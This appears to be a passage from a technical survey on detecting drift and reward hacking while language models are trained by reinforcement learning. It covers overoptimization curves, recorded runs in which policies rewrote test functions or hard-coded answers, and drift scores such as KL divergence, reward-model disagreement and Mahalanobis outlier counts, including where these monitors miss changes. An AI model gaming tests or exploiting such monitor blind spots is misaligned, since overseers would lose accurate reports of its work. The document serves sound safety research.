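Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio between showing the flaw and doing the task well, using the first 60 steps of each run, before any hacking had set in. A ratio below 1 means that the two tended not to occur together. The two self-praise runs, which reached onset last, had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57. The three runs that reached it earliest had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. This pattern fits the formula, which predicts a slower rise for a flaw that usually comes with a worse answer, because such a flaw gains less from the same bonus. However, six runs are too few to exclude other explanations, and the flaws differ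 in how hard they are to produce.

How difficult a flaw is to produce seems to matter after onset too. The flaw's incidence rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset in every run except the one with the fixed format, out of six. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to use each flaw, it produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the others in 95% or more.

The update rule also changes the rate. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) show in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that, for rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO in effect weights each prompt by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on it, so prompts that the policy nearly always fails or solves count for little. Suppose that the rare behaviour above is the only way to earn a reward, and that its log-odds rise in proportion to this weight, again by 0.05 a step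 when p is 50%. The behaviour would then need about 549 steps to reach 5%, but only another 165 to reach 95%. Compared with the constant-rate case, reaching 5% takes seven times as long but going from 5% to 95% takes only 40% longer, so the rise looks even more like a jump.

The growth of rare behaviours also depends on chance. A batch of 256 responses has a 77% chance of containing no example of a behaviour that occurs 0.1% of the time, and an update cannot directly reinforce a response that isn't in the batch. When an example is sampled and earns a high reward, its update can be large. According to *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), the change to a sampled action's logit (its log-probability before rescaling) is proportional to one minus the action's probability, so rare actions receive the largest individual changes. The early growth of a rare behaviour is therefore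 likely to be uneven, and two runs with identical settings can diverge at this stage.

Smooth formulas describe the average over chance variation in individual steps. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO's expected updates as a continuous flow, which approximates the steps well when the learning rate is small. Developers usually also vary the learning rate during a run, which speeds up or slows down all of the policy's changes at once.

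By contrast, if a behaviour takes over different prompts at different times, its share averaged over all prompts rises more gradually than its share on any one of them. In one of Heckel and colleagues' runs, on arithmetic puzzles, many prompts still had low success rates at step 220, long after the policy had learned to solve others.

### True reward and distance moved

So far the argument concerns what the policy produces. Gao and colleagues measured how the quality of its responses changed with distance, in experiments from 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the true reward (the large reward model's score) followed

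R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that they fitted to the data and R is zero at the start. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays the same and the small reward model picks the best of n responses. There the curve was R(d) = d(a − b·d), with its own constants.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly linearly. If both relationships held exactly, a run whose true reward peaked at step 100 would be back at its starting quality around step 272. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model failing on unfamiliar responses.

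Gao and colleagues found these curves by trying different forms. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, so it is of little use for the first steps of a run. They have better evidence for the best-of-n curve, because they chose it using data up to about 6 nats and then found that it also fit data up to 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which puts the peak at a larger d. Policy size made almost no difference to the divergence at which the true reward peaked, though they compared only two sizes.

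Later work supports the general shape of the curve more than its exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. Both the formula and the quadratic in d would serve as rough descriptions, and the choice between them matters mainly when extrapolating far past the peak.

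The square root has a simple explanation. Suppose that the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each probability by exp(τr) shifts the mean reward by τσ² and leaves the spread unchanged, at a cost of τ²σ²/2 nats. Eliminating τ gives

gain in reward = σ√(2·KL).

If τ grows by the same amount at each step, the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, much as Gao and colleagues observed.

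This calculation also partly justifies the running example, in which a score's mean rises steadily while its spread stays the same. A score that is jointly normal with the reward behaves this way under exponential reweighting, and its mean shifts by its correlation with the reward times √(2·KL), in standard deviations. At 8 nats, the mean reward would have risen by 4 standard deviations. The score in the running example rises by 0.25 standard deviations over 400 steps, so if the run ended at 8 nats, the score's correlation with the reward would be only about 0.06. A score can therefore drift very slowly while the policy moves a long way, and the slow drift may only mean that the score measures something nearly uncorrelated with the reward.

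Aouad and colleagues add a limit that comes from the preference data. In their model, where true rewards are normal and M is the number of comparisons, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where q is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain divergence, moving farther cannot buy more true reward, because the comparisons contain too little information. The limit rises very slowly with more data.

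Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest, the peak true reward was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992. A linear fit against log M was almost as good, at 0.990, but one against M reached only 0.571. The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. They obtained these results by selecting and reweighting responses from a fixed model, and leave tests with policy training to future work.

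### When hacking takes over in recorded runs

Deng and colleagues provide the largest set of step-by-step records of one behaviour taking over. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. Using the loophole earned the same reward as solving the problem. In 305 of the 325 runs, the policy could write its own version of the function that tested its code. In the other 20, it could hard-code the answers to examples shown in the prompt. The runs cover 33 training recipes, which differ in model size, prompt order, learning rate and other settings. The default batch was 256 responses, as in the running example.

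Deng and colleagues found that the hacking rate before training did not determine the onset (half of responses hacking). Some policies that hacked more often at first took substantially longer to reach it. The log-odds example makes this less surprising. At a constant rate, onset comes after

log((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (rise in log-odds per step)

steps, where p₀ is the starting share. Starting at 1% instead of 0.1% brings the onset forward by only 46 steps, from 138 to 92, while halving the rate doubles the wait. A behaviour that starts at 1% and rises by 0.025 a step reaches 50% at step 184, well after the rarer but faster one.

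The training recipe affected when reward hacking began, even when the starting policy was the same. Sampling more responses per prompt could make hacking start earlier, presumably because the policy found the loophole sooner. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did.

Repeated runs of the same recipe also went wrong at different times, so one run appears to be a poor guide to when the next will. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times with the larger model, then used five of each recipe's runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last.

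Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, did better, although they fitted it only to ten runs of the smaller model. For each problem, it tracks the log-odds of a correct response and of a hacking response, relative to all other responses. At each simulated step, it draws responses at random and adjusts the log-odds according to the rewards, including those on other problems. On the eight recipes not used for fitting, its median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

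Of the eight recipes, the one with the lowest learning rate makes these averages look better than they should. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because its runs usually ended before onset, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is still lower, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the real runs.

The results support the idea that a hacking behaviour spreads through a series of fairly regular changes in log-odds, with chance playing a large part. However, they come from small models, and all eight test recipes used the same pool of problems and the same loophole. SimHack also requires runs already labelled for hacking. Developers would not have these labels for an unknown loophole, which is when they would most want a drift detector.

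### Movement outside the responses

The measures above all concern responses, but an update changes the parameters of the whole model, so it can also change the probability the model assigns to the text of a prompt. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting distribution over prompts the policy-induced query distribution, and tracks how far it moves from the starting model's while the training prompts stay the same.

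Researchers trained models with GRPO on about 8,500 mathematics problems, using a small KL penalty on the responses. In the plotted run, the divergence over responses, which is the usual measure of how far a policy has moved, stayed nearly flat, while the estimated divergence over queries rose throughout. The model was therefore still changing in a way that the usual measure barely showed.

The comparison is uneven because the penalty limited the divergence over responses, while nothing limited the other divergence. The estimate is also approximate, because a true KL divergence would require prompts sampled from the current model, and Zhou and colleagues used the fixed training prompts.

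They then replaced the penalty on responses with a penalty on the query distribution, and gave more weight to prompts that were typical for the starting model. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, across a range of sampling temperatures, rose from 27.4% to 33.6%. This suggests that drift in the query distribution may be harmful, but they made both changes at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the new penalty alone.

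Given this finding, a drift score based on the query distribution could reveal movement that the response divergence misses. But a reward model scores responses, and a change in the probability the policy assigns to its prompts need not make any response less like the reward model's training data. Zhou and colleagues did not investigate whether the query distribution shifts before the responses change.

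### Gradual and abrupt movement

When training conditions are roughly constant, log-odds, the square root of the KL divergence and average scores related to the reward tend to move gradually. The share of responses showing a behaviour instead follows an S-shaped curve, and the change can look abrupt on a plot of the whole run.

Even where that curve is steepest, the change from one batch to the next is small compared with sampling noise. In the log-odds example, the share rises by at most 1.25 percentage points a step. Sampling noise in a batch of 256 has a standard deviation of 3.1 points when the true share is 50%, so the difference between two batches has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. A detector that compared each batch only with the one before would therefore have to detect a change of less than a third of a standard deviation, even while the behaviour was spreading fastest. Over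 the 20 steps around the midpoint, the share rises by about 24 points, more than five times the standard deviation of the difference between two batches, so the change is much easier to detect.

Most abrupt changes from one step to the next come from outside this process, such as when developers switch to new prompts, replace the reward model or introduce a bug. Resetting the KL reference also causes a jump, but only in the logged divergence. The main exception within ordinary training is when the policy happens to sample a rare, well-rewarded response. This can change the course of a run, but it adds at most one unusual response to that step's batch, and its effect on later batches may take dozens of steps to become visible.

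## Scores that turn a batch of responses into a number to follow

To compare batches from distant training steps, a detector must first reduce each batch to a number. It can calculate that number from the policy's probabilities, the rewards of several reward models, or the responses' embeddings. How it pools the responses in a batch matters as much as which score it uses.

### KL divergence from the starting model

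The simplest score is the estimated KL divergence, which is the difference in log-probability between the policy and the starting model, averaged over the batch. It rose throughout training in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so over a long run it is a dependable sign that the policy has moved away from the starting model.

The estimate is much noisier relative to the divergence at the start of training. If rewards are normal and the policy reweights responses exponentially, the differences within a batch have a standard deviation of √(2·KL), so the average over 256 responses has a standard error of √(2·KL)/16. At 8 nats the standard error is 0.25, which hardly matters. At 0.01 nats it is 0.009, almost as large as the divergence, and a single batch can easily give a negative estimate. The divergence has to reach about 0.07 nats before it is three times the standard error.

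An average can also hide a concentrated change. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses competition mathematics problems to compare the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, token by token, with versions trained by two reinforcement learning recipes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) was near zero at most positions, even for the recipe without a KL penalty. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of five tokens in a 1,000-token response by one nat each and leaves the rest unchanged. The total change of 5 nats makes the response about 150 times as probable, but the average is only 0.005 nats per token. A developer who logs the average could easily overlook this. The total, however, grows when responses get longer, even if the change per token stays the same. It would help to record the largest differences at single tokens as well.

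The same divergence can also mean different things under different training methods. Picking the best of n responses produces a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect on the reward, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. A threshold based on past runs may therefore not suit a new training method.

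### Disagreement among several reward models

Disagreement among reward models is directly connected to the reward, unlike the divergence. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can fit them equally well and still rate unfamiliar responses differently. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) rescales each model's rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then defines disagreement on a response as the standard deviation of its rewards across the models. The average disagreement over a batch can serve as a drift score. Liu and colleagues recommend in their survey tracking this kind of disagreement during training, along with the distribution of rewards.

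*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement between reward models during reinforcement learning. At each of three sizes, the researchers pretrained five small language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on summary comparisons, which gave 25 reward models per size. Accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point among models of the same size. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per validation prompt and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Training lowered the rank correlation, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Agreement was also substantially lower between reward models built on different pretrained models, so an ensemble made by repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute but is less sensitive.

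The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so two models can rank every response identically and still have scores that differ by an offset, which is the same for all responses to a prompt but varies between prompts. A detector would count that offset as disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training objective that pulls the rewards for the two responses in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

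Low disagreement does not mean that the rewards are right, because all the models may make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. For J models with independent individual parts,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement now means the average squared difference from the ensemble's mean reward. With five models and Var(u) = 1, disagreement averages 0.8 regardless of the shared error. If Var(c) increases from 0 to 4, the variance of the average error increases from 0.2 to 4.2 and disagreement doesn't change at all. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can recover the shared part from the rewards alone. Raising a response's true quality by some amount and lowering every model's error by the same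 amount leaves all the rewards as they were.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in practice. Policies trained against their ensembles still learned to write overly long summaries or overuse formulaic answer formats, because every reward model in the ensemble overrated such outputs.

When disagreement is already low, small changes in it are also a poor guide to quality. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the judgements of a larger one and measured how the disagreement between the two correlated with the larger model's reward. The correlation was −0.05 on the starting model's responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy they had trained to find text that the first model rated highly and the second rated poorly. The second correlation is stronger partly because of how those responses were found. The weak correlation on the starting model's responses suggests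 that a slight rise in disagreement early in a run might show that the outputs have changed, but not that they have got worse.

### Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

A reward model also converts each response into a list of numbers, called a representation, before computing the reward. Responses with similar representations are similar in the features the model has learned to use, so the distance between representations is a natural measure of drift.

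Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model whose representations suit this purpose. Their model, InfoRM, has an encoder that gives each response a mean and a spread on each of 128 or 256 coordinates. A small network then calculates the reward from a random draw with those means and spreads. When people prefer response A to response B, training maximises

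log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − β · [KL(A) + KL(B)],

where KL(A) is the divergence between the distribution of A's draw and a standard normal distribution. The first term favours correct predictions of preference. The second is a charge for information about the response, so training tends to remove whatever doesn't help to predict preferences. This design is known as an information bottleneck.

Miao and colleagues' drift score, Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), takes five steps:

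1. Compute InfoRM's representations of a set of responses from the supervised model (the policy before reinforcement learning) and a set from the current policy.
2. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the supervised model's representations.
3. For each response from the current policy, with representation s, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
4. Convert d² into a p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom per coordinate would be larger.
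5. Report the share of the policy's responses with p below 0.01.

The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how much each coordinate normally varies. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 standard deviations on the first and 5 on the second. For normally distributed representations with 128 coordinates, d² averages 128 with a standard deviation of 16, and p falls below 0.01 when d² passes about 168. An unchanged policy should then have a MOP of about 1%.

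The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and prompts from fifteen datasets. To identify reward hacking, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each response was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Across all the models and datasets, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had a much larger Mahalanobis distance from the supervised model's responses than the others did. Euclidean and cosine distances, tested with one model and one dataset, did not separate the two groups clearly, because the Euclidean distances overlapped heavily and the cosine distances were nearly all close to zero.

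MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, except in runs that used InfoRM as the reward model, where it remained low. Miao and colleagues plotted these curves on all fifteen datasets for Llama2-7B, but on only three datasets for the other three models.

### How far the evidence goes

MOP counts outliers in InfoRM's space, so it almost inevitably rises when they appear. Miao and colleagues cite this coincidence as part of their evidence that MOP detects reward hacking accurately, but GPT-4's comparisons of the trained policy with the supervised model are better evidence. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate fell markedly late in training. On both datasets tested, stopping Llama2-7B's training early based on MOP gave a higher win rate than either completing the run or using a KL penalty. This is encouraging, although many earlier stopping points would also have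 helped in a run that gets worse towards the end.

The GPT-4 labels cover only three fairly obvious faults, and Miao and colleagues show the separation in plots, without an AUROC or a false-alarm rate. This makes it hard to judge how well MOP would detect a subtler flaw.

MOP also depends on InfoRM, so developers can't apply it to whatever reward model they already have. When Miao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an ordinary reward model's representations, the outliers were more dispersed and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Developers can still keep their usual reward model for training and train InfoRM separately as a monitor, as Miao and colleagues did for the runs with ordinary reward models.

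InfoRM's compression makes outliers in its space meaningful, but it may also hide other changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that every evaluator compresses what people want, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same reward. If InfoRM gives two such responses the same representation, no distance in its space can distinguish them.

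The chi-squared p-values require the supervised model's representations to be approximately normal, so Miao and colleagues keep only those inside a high-probability ellipsoid. But an unchanged policy would still produce the kinds of response that this filter removed. If these made up 5% of the supervised model's output and all lay beyond the cut-off, MOP would start at 5% or more rather than the nominal 1%. To get a more reliable baseline, developers can run fresh, unfiltered responses from the supervised model through the same steps and use the share that falls beyond the cut-off. Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish, so their results may not carry over to the raw representations.

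Developers may want to subtract the distance from the reward during training, as Miao and colleagues do in one of their methods. Once a score is part of the training objective, a low score is no longer independent evidence that the responses are still ordinary.

### Counting extreme responses or averaging the batch

MOP only counts responses beyond a cut-off, so it discards information and can stay almost flat when the whole batch shifts slightly. In the running example, 1% of the starting model's scores lie beyond a cut-off of 2.33. By step 300 the mean has risen by 0.1875, but the share beyond the cut-off has risen only to 1.6%. The table compares this count with the batch mean, with each alarm threshold set to trigger on 1.5% of unchanged batches.

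| Reading from 256 responses | Expected value at the start | Expected value at step 300 | Rise in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number beyond the 1% cut-off | 2.6 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Batch mean | 0 | 0.1875 | 3.0 | 80% |

The count would need about nine times as many responses as the mean to show the change equally clearly. The count stays the same when a response's score moves from 0 to 0.19 or from 1 to 1.19, and nearly all the responses in the batch have moved this way.

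The count detects a change better than the mean when a few responses change a lot. Suppose that five of the 256 responses score 4 and the rest are unchanged. The batch mean rises by only 1.25 of its standard deviations, while the expected count rises to 7.5, or 3.1 standard deviations above normal. A new trick that appears in 2% of responses would produce this pattern, whereas a gradual change of tone across all responses would look like the running example. Once a detector has the scores, calculating both the mean and the count takes little extra computation, so there is little reason not to record both.

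In a space with many coordinates, the count is even less sensitive to small movements. Suppose all representations are normally distributed with 128 coordinates, and every response moves by the same amount in one direction. The share of responses with p below 0.01 then changes as follows.

| Movement, in standard deviations | Share with p below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 9% |
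| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 86% |

The squared distance adds up ordinary variation in all 128 coordinates, so a movement of 2 adds only 4 to a quantity whose standard deviation is 16. The share therefore stays low and then rises sharply even if the policy moves at a steady rate. Miao and colleagues' curves have this shape. They may reflect a sudden change in behaviour, or a behaviour spreading along an S-shaped curve, but a sharp rise in MOP does not prove that anything new began at that step.

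Averaging the representations before measuring their distance from the reference makes the distance far more sensitive to drift. For an unchanged policy, 256 times the squared Mahalanobis distance of the batch's average representation is also about 128, with a standard deviation of 16. If every response moves by one standard deviation, this quantity rises by 256, or 16 of its standard deviations, while MOP rises from 1% to 1.2%. These figures assume that the detector has the exact reference mean and covariance.

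### Comparing whole batches

The average representation of a set of responses can stay the same even when the responses change, for example if half become more formal and half less formal. A two-sample statistic can detect such changes by comparing the full distributions of the two sets of responses.

One of the standard choices is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two responses. With x and x′ from the current batch and y and y′ from the reference set,

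MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

If the two distributions are the same, responses are as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) leaves out each response's comparison with itself so that the estimate averages exactly zero in this case. Including those comparisons would make the average slightly positive.

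The kernel determines which changes MMD can detect. If k(x, y) is the product of the two responses' scores, MMD² is the squared difference between the batches' mean scores, so a change in spread alone has no effect on it. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) explains that under a *characteristic* kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is characteristic. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule that sets its width σ to the median distance between responses. It would be sensible to fix σ at the start of a monitored run, because recalculating it for every batch would alter the scale of the readings as the policy changed.

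*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies MMD to text without a representation space, to check whether a commercial service is running the language model it advertises. The kernel depends on the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two completions have different tokens. The test worked well for detecting fine-tuning, watermarking and compressed versions of a model. Fine-tuning is the closest of these to drift, but the test compares two separate models instead of neighbouring steps in one run. The Hamming distance is also crude, because one extra word at the start of a response shifts all the later tokens and can make two nearly identical answers look completely different.

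*IDRF* (2026) uses a related statistic to measure how far training on a reward had moved a text generator from real customer reviews. For each review, the researchers compute a gradient, which describes how to change the parameters of a separate language model, GPT-2-large, so that it predicts the review better. They average the gradients over 50 generated reviews and subtract the average over 50 real ones. They then repeat this with 50 different reviews from each set and take the inner product of the two differences. A real difference between the sets appears in both halves and makes the product positive, whereas independent sampling errors cancel on average. The researchers also compared real reviews with other real reviews and got scores consistent with zero, a useful check for any drift score.

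A score that can detect many kinds of change is less sensitive to each one. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) concerns this loss of sensitivity in spaces with many dimensions. In the running example, if the shift of 0.1875 occurs in one unknown direction among 128, the squared distance of the batch average rises by only about half a standard deviation. If the detector already tracked the right direction, its score would rise by three standard deviations.

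Developers can instead test a few features they care about, such as length or the frequency of apologies. *You've Changed* (2025) does this for linguistic features of generated text, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the scores in the running example, the true gap at step 300 is at most 7.5 percentage points. With 256 responses on each side, the measured gap must exceed about 12 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would often miss the change. The expected difference between the two batch means is 2.1 standard errors. It would be 3 if the starting mean were known exactly, so a large reference set helps. Each added feature raises the chance of a false alarm, so a detector that tracks dozens of features needs a stricter threshold for each.

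## Choosing the reference set while the policy moves

Whether a batch of responses looks unusual depends on what the detector compares it with. The reference set can stay fixed from the start of training, be updated as the policy changes, or accumulate everything the policy has produced. By the end of the running example, the same drift measures 4 standard deviations against one reference and 0.07 against another.

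### Five candidates

| Reference set | Type | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's training responses | Fixed | Are the outputs unlike those the reward model learned from? |
| The starting model's responses | Fixed | Has the policy changed since training began? |
| Outputs of a recent checkpoint | Sliding | Has the policy just changed? |
| All outputs so far | Growing | Is this batch unlike the run's average? |
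| Responses that people checked recently | Fixed until the next check | Has the policy moved since someone last confirmed the rewards? |

To tell whether the policy has left the validated region, a detector needs a reference set that represents that region. Held-out responses from the reward model's dataset are a better guide to where the reward works than the responses it was trained on. Both have been judged, but the reward model was fitted to the judgements of its training responses, so it probably errs less on them than on other responses of the same kind. The dataset may also contain responses from several models, and then even the starting policy's outputs can look unusual.

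Using the starting model's responses as the reference avoids this second problem, because the gap is then zero when training begins, apart from sampling noise. Developers can also generate as many of these responses as their budget allows. But the responses represent the validated region only if the judgements covered similar ones. If the comparisons came from an older model, the policy may already be outside the validated region at step 0, and a detector using this reference would never show it.

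Recently checked responses are the most direct reference for deciding whether to trust the reward, but they are the hardest to obtain. A recent checkpoint is poorly suited to that decision, though it is useful for finding software faults. The pool of all outputs so far is not well suited to either purpose, and its advantages are mainly statistical, as explained below.

Whichever reference set developers choose, its responses should answer the same mix of prompts as the new responses. Some of the recipes that Deng and colleagues tried put the easy problems first. A detector that compared late batches with early ones in such a run could report drift even if the policy never changed.

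### A steady rise against each reference

In the running example, the batch mean rises by 0.01 of its standard deviation at each step. The gap between the batch mean and the mean of a large fixed set of the starting model's responses is therefore 0.01t standard deviations at step t.

The gap from the batch ten steps earlier is 0.01t − 0.01(t − 10) = 0.1 at every step. Both batches are noisy, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2, and the gap is only about 0.07 standard deviations.

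A growing pool contains everything from step 0 through the previous step. Its average is about halfway between the starting value and the current one, so it differs from the current value by about 0.005t. The pool soon becomes so large that its noise hardly matters.

| Step | Fixed reference | Batch ten steps earlier | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
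| 200 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 2.0 |

Running for longer does not help the sliding reference, since its gap would still be 0.07 at step 40,000. For a gap of 3 standard deviations, the earlier batch would have to come from 424 steps back, and the run has only 400. Averaging several batches on each side helps. The latest 50 batches differ from the 50 before them by 2.5 standard deviations, but with ten on each side the difference is only 0.22. The window has to be long enough for the drift to build up within it, and developers don't know in advance how fast the policy will drift. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) likewise lists window length among the settings that affect the performance of existing streaming detectors.

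A sliding reference does better when a behaviour spreads quickly. In the earlier log-odds example, the share of responses showing the rare behaviour rises over the ten steps around step 138 by 2.8 times the noise in the difference between two batches, so a sliding reference has a fair chance of catching it. By step 400, nearly every response shows the behaviour, but the gap from the sliding reference is zero because the same was true at step 390. The gap is 35 points from the growing pool, where about 65% of responses show the behaviour, and almost 100 points from the starting model's responses, where 0.1% do.

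After a drift stops, the gap from the growing pool also shrinks gradually, because the pool takes in more of the drifted outputs. If the rise in the running example ended at step 200, the gap from a fixed reference would stay at 2, but the gap from the pool would fall from 1 at step 200 to 0.5 at step 400, even though the policy would be no closer to where it started.

### Contamination of a growing pool

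An abrupt jump produces a different pattern. Suppose the batch mean rises by 3 standard deviations at step 100 and stays there. After k of the new batches have entered the pool, the gap is

3 × 100/(100 + k).

After the jump, the gap begins at its full size of 3, falls to 2 after 50 steps and to 1.5 after 100, and is 0.75 at the end of the run. If the detector does not catch the jump early, it becomes less likely to catch it with every batch. Under steady drift, the gap grows instead, at half the rate of the drift.

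In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this effect test-time contamination. They studied detectors that rank each new score among the reference scores and convert the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. While nothing has changed, the p-values average 0.5. A test martingale (a running measure of evidence that cannot grow on average without a change) adds up their departures from that pattern. In the standard version, every new score joins the reference pool. When they simulated a change at observation 300, the average p-value jumped and then sank back towards 0.5 with the growing pool, but stayed high with a fixed reference.

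The growing pool's one advantage is that it can guarantee a limit on false alarms without a model of the scores. The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The p-values are then independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, whatever the scores' distribution. A fixed reference loses this independence because every comparison uses the same finite sample.

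According to *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026), contamination is worst when the change comes early, because new observations then quickly make up much of the pool. A policy in training is an extreme case because it changes from the first update, so the only uncontaminated responses are those that developers collected before training. If they had collected 1,000 in the running example, new outputs would outnumber these within four steps, and the original responses would make up less than 1% of the pool by the end.

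Bhattacharyya and Ramdas describe the limiting case of this effect. If the change happens at a fixed time and the stream continues, the pre-change data become a negligible fraction of the sample, and the statistic adapts to the new data. A late change leaves the pool cleaner, but a standard martingale can lose much of its value during the long period before the change and must recover before it can raise an alarm. In one of their examples, the detection delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change. This delay comes from how the martingale accumulates evidence, so a fixed reference set would not remove it.

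Before these papers, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reported poor detection in simulations where the class proportions changed sharply. Only a small fraction of the martingales detected a shift that lowered classification accuracy by more than 10%.

Fixed references do seem to detect gradual change sooner in simulations, though the simulated changes were far quicker than policy drift. Kuang and Xia repeated nine simulations by Shaer and colleagues, each with 1,000 reference observations. Their own fixed-reference method needed between 10.5% and 42.1% fewer observations than the growing pool to reach an 80% chance of detection. In the three gradual settings, the mean rose by 0.015, 0.03 or 0.05 standard deviations per observation. The running example rises by 0.000625 per step of 256 responses, so even the slowest simulated drift was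 about 6,000 times as fast per response.

None of these tests was designed for a system that is supposed to change. Their null hypothesis is that the new data come from the same distribution as the old, which is false in reinforcement learning after the first update. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a related question about models that adapt during use: how useful is the exchangeability assumption when the monitored learner itself produces the scores? With enough data, a sensitive test against the starting model should raise an alarm in every successful run, so the alarm shows only when the change became detectable.

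### What resetting the KL reference hides

The model that anchors the KL penalty is also a reference, and developers who change it mostly do so to help optimisation. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that a penalty relative to a fixed model helps prevent incoherent text but also limits how far the policy can improve.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. To avoid this, ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarts the optimiser's internal state. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same technique for the same reason.

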